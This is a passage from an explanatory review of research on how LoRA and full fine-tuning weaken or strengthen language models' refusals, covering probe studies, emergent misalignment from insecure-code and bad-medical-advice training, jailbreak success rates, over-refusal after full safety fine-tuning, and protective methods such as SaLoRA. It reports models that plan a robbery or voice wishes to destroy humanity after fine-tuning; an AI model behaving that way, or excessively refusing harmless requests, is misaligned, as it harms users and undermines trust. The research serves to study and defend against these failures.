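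The dataset mattered more than the training method. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama on school mathematics or medical exam questions, the model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Of all the LoRA runs on these two kinds of data, only training OLMo-2-13B on mathematics clearly weakened refusals.

Cao and colleagues then asked whether the weakened models could still recognise a harmful request. They trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the model's features at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins, which belongs to the fixed text that marks the assistant's turn.

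At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusals, the typical separation at this point was 38% of the original, compared with 87% in the others. In the fully fine-tuned versions of Llama, the separation was 23–26%, slightly lower than the 27–34% in the LoRA versions that had also lost refusals.

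A request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 in the original Llama, measured just before the answer. On this scale, 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After LoRA training on general instructions, the request scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on mathematics, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

The models had therefore kept the information but had become less likely to act on it. This agrees with the LLaVA results, where readiness to refuse fell much more than the ability to distinguish unsafe questions from safe ones. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never have used the exact signal the probe found in refusing requests.

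### How much to trust the automatic scores

These studies label answers by matching refusal phrases or by using other language models. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, checked one such classifier against people. They used LoRA to fine-tune Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual language model, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which model had written each answer, also found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large.

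The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions, so it seems to have reacted partly to a change in style. The exact rates in studies with automatic scoring are therefore uncertain, but their ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning would be wrong only if the two methods changed the style of the answers in different ways.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also replaced the trained update with random weight changes that matched its size in every part of the model. The trained update had raised the flagged rate in Korean by 14.1 points in that run, but neither of two random updates raised it detectably. The size of the weight changes therefore can't explain the damage by itself, and their direction also matters.

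If fine-tuning mostly weakens the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, a small amount of the right data might maintain that link. Nikkumbh and colleagues added to the training data five copies each of 47 refusals that the original model had written. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

### Emergent misalignment

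Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, researchers train a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and the model then sometimes expresses misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity when asked about something else.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on this task. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a language-only model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. They repeated the comparison with bad medical advice. The table shows the share of the instruction-tuned model's answers that were coherent but misaligned.

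| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, average of four runs | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice, one run | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice, one run | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The difference on insecure code is small in absolute terms but held up across repetitions. LoRA caused clear misbehaviour in four of the five, while full fine-tuning caused almost none in any of them. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference. When both methods used the same rate, 3.5% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.1% after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning at rates from 0.000003 to 0.00005 and found little or no misalignment at any of them.

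The fully fine-tuned model often replied in code, which left fewer answers that could show misaligned opinions. In a related model trained on code, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answers in ordinary prose from about a quarter to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so the code replies do not seem to have hidden much misalignment.

Full fine-tuning gave no such protection against bad medical advice, and training on that advice led to broad misbehaviour with both methods. The medical advice is openly harmful, whereas the training text never mentions the flaws in the code.

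### The capacity account

Drake and Eberstadt explain these results by how much room each method has to learn the task:

1. The original model already contains a direction in its features that, when strengthened, makes it misbehave in general. They call this a misalignment persona.
2. A model that misbehaves in general is also somewhat more likely to write insecure code. For a low-rank adapter, with little room to learn the specific flaws, strengthening the persona is a cheap way to lower the training loss.
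3. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the flaws themselves. Strengthening the persona then brings no further benefit.
4. Openly harmful medical advice is already close to general misbehaviour, so learning to give it leads there whichever method one uses.

As an invented example, suppose strengthening the persona takes one direction and lowers the loss by 0.5, while learning the flaws takes 40 directions and lowers it by 1.0. A rank-1 adapter can only strengthen the persona. Full fine-tuning can learn the flaws, and if the persona helps only by making those same flaws more likely, strengthening it as well would not lower the loss further.

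Several results fit this account. After LoRA training on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Moving the model's features towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code before training, but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

In a further test, Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training examples that presented the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise. This gave the flaws an explanation other than a harmful persona. In each of three LoRA runs, none of the 800 answers was misaligned.

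They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment simply because it moves the weights further. Limiting the size of a full update did not make it behave like a low-rank one. They penalised distance from the original weights until the model stopped writing insecure code, and misaligned answers never exceeded 1.1%.

This account is still incomplete. Moving towards the persona lowered the loss on secure code about 70% as much as on insecure code, so much of the benefit was unrelated to the flaws. Higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so rank and amount of learning changed together. When the researchers repeated the rank experiment on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed low at every rank.

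Suppressing the persona does not always reduce misalignment either. Blocking it during LoRA training on insecure code did reduce misalignment, as the account predicts. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. They suggest that the training compensated by strengthening the persona even more.

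### Rank and images in Gemma 3

Gulati and Raval studied emergent misalignment in Gemma3-4B, which takes images as input. They trained it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then tested it on general questions, some with images and some without. They used only LoRA, so their results can't show whether full fine-tuning would have been safer.

In Gulati and Raval's experiments, misalignment rose with rank, the reverse of what Drake and Eberstadt saw with insecure code. At rank 128, the average misalignment score out of 100 was 70.71 on questions with images and 41.19 on text, compared with 1.19 on text at rank 8. This is consistent with the capacity account, because the training answers were openly harmful and a larger adapter could learn them better. But Gulati and Raval kept the learning rate fixed and set α equal to the rank, so the larger adapters probably also took larger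 steps, which could explain part of the rise.

One of their numbers needs checking, because the score on questions with images is 39.12 ± 1.51 both for the rank-8 adapter and for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. The second experiment appears to have used rank 128, so an exact match is very unlikely, and one result was probably copied in place of the other. The claim that 10% harmful data does more than half the damage of 100% depends on this number, but the rise with rank doesn't, because it also appears in the text scores.

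Gulati and Raval also made the scores deliberately pessimistic by sampling three answers to each question and keeping the worst. Averaging the three scores instead lowers the rank-128 score on images from 70.71 to 55.23 but doesn't change the overall pattern.

The gap between the image and text results doesn't show that images are inherently more dangerous, because the two tests used different questions. Every training example also included an image, so the model may have learned to behave unsafely mainly when the input contains one.

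### Adding refusals with LoRA

Developers can also fine-tune a model to make it safer, aiming to teach it to refuse harmful requests without damaging its other skills. The usual argument for LoRA is stronger in this case.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three language-only models on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. They then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded, and tested the models' mathematics and general knowledge.

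| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Full | 0.1% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full | 0.1% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| LoRA | 0.5% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Full | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| LoRA | 7.2% | 12.6% | 53.4% |

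Full fine-tuning stopped almost every jailbreak, but partly by making the models refuse too much. Mou and colleagues found that the models often refused harmless requests, and a score of 9% on the four-option multiple-choice knowledge test is well below the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA stopped slightly fewer jailbreaks but did far less harm to the models' usefulness.

Adding general instructions to the training data made full fine-tuning less damaging to the model's knowledge, but less effective against jailbreaks. Llama's knowledge score recovered to 63.4%, while its jailbreak rate rose to 15.3%, close to its starting level. LoRA without any general data did better than this on jailbreaks and mathematics. However, the table compares only one training recipe per method, and a gentler full fine-tuning run might have refused fewer harmless requests.

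*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a similar advantage in three language models trained to reason at length. Full fine-tuning on refusals made these models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. A rank-1 adapter was enough, and adapting one MLP matrix per layer in only the middle third of the layers worked almost as well as adapting it in every layer.

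### Why a rank limit can protect old skills

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their results with a simplified model in which a single matrix W₀ performs an old task perfectly. Inputs for the new task contain a strong signal, in directions the old task doesn't use, and weak noise in all other directions. The correct output depends only on the signal. The best solution to the new task therefore sets the weights to zero in every noise direction, including those the old task needs, so full fine-tuning erases the old task completely if run to convergence.

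LoRA can change only r directions. If the new task needs r₀ of them, the remaining r − r₀ go towards removing noise, and each erases part of the old task. Leaving out terms that become negligible when the noise is weak, the loss on the old task is at most

C (r − r₀) / D

C is the average squared size of the correct outputs, which is also the loss if the matrix always outputs zero. D is the sum of the squared singular values of W₀ divided by the largest of them, so it is large when the old task relies on many directions about equally. For example, if D is 100 and the new task needs one direction, a rank-8 adapter causes at most 7% of the loss that would come from erasing the old task entirely.

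However, the result for full fine-tuning assumes that training runs to convergence. Suppose each step halves the error in the weights for the new task, and the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal. The old weights then shrink by 0.5% per step. After ten steps, the error in the new task's weights has fallen to 0.1% of its original size, while the old weights have kept 95% of theirs. Stopping there would protect the old task without limiting the rank of the update.

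The theory also predicts that LoRA will work less well when the old skill relies on few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is such a skill, and LoRA did lose its advantage when they added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. But that model was also much smaller than the others. Mou and colleagues saw LoRA preserve ordinary conversation well in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the type of skill may not explain why LoRA lost its advantage.

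### SaLoRA: an adapter that avoids safety features

Another approach is to change the adapter so that ordinary fine-tuning can't overwrite the features involved in refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *SaLoRA*. For each adapted matrix, they:

1. Run about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the original model.
2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of the matrix's output on this text, and store them as the columns of U.
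3. Build the fixed matrix C = I − UUᵀ, which removes those directions from any vector it multiplies.
4. Train A and B as usual, but pass the adapter's output through C.

If A₀ and B₀ are the starting values, the change to the weight matrix is

ΔW = C(BA − B₀A₀)

Because UᵀC is zero, the adapter adds nothing in the protected directions for any input. For example, if the output had two coordinates and the first were the protected direction, SaLoRA would add (0, 2) where an ordinary adapter would add (3, 2).

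The guarantee applies to each matrix separately. Adapters in earlier layers can change the input to a later matrix, and its original weights may then produce a different output in the protected directions.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on general instructions and tested them on harmful requests held out from AdvBench. These are the shares of harmful answers with rank-16 adapters:

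| Model | Before | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA removed most of the damage in every model. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to choose the protected directions, so SaLoRA may work less well on other kinds of harm. But when attacked with one automated jailbreak method, the SaLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B remained about as safe as the original.

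The models learned no less with SaLoRA than with LoRA. After training on common-sense questions, Llama-2-chat-7B averaged 62.9% on eight tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. This result is largely due to SaLoRA's starting values for A and B, which Li and colleagues calculate from the new task's data. With LoRA's usual starting values, models learned less with SaLoRA than with LoRA, so restricting the adapter does reduce learning by itself.

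Keeping a model close to its original state also preserves any faults it already had. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to almost half the requests before fine-tuning, and still did so for nearly a third after fine-tuning with SaLoRA.

Li and colleagues designed SaLoRA after finding that LoRA had changed the model's features for harmful text. A probe trained on the original Llama-2-chat-7B lost more than 10% of its accuracy in every layer after fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that similar probes still worked. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' probe classified requests together with their replies, while Cao and colleagues got their most stable readings at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also found that, just before the answer, a fixed probe missed many harmful requests, although it still ranked them above the harmless ones.

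In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) provide further evidence that protecting these features helps. Training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on ten harmful examples quickly weakened the features linked to refusal, and harmful compliance rose as they weakened. Their method trains small edits to the model's features instead of its weights, and penalises any part of an edit that falls in the directions linked to refusal. They report that harmful compliance stayed close to the original model's while performance on the new tasks remained competitive.

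Neither kind of protection depends on low rank. Multiplying the update from full fine-tuning by SaLoRA's matrix C, or penalising the update's effect on the same features, would protect the same directions equally well.
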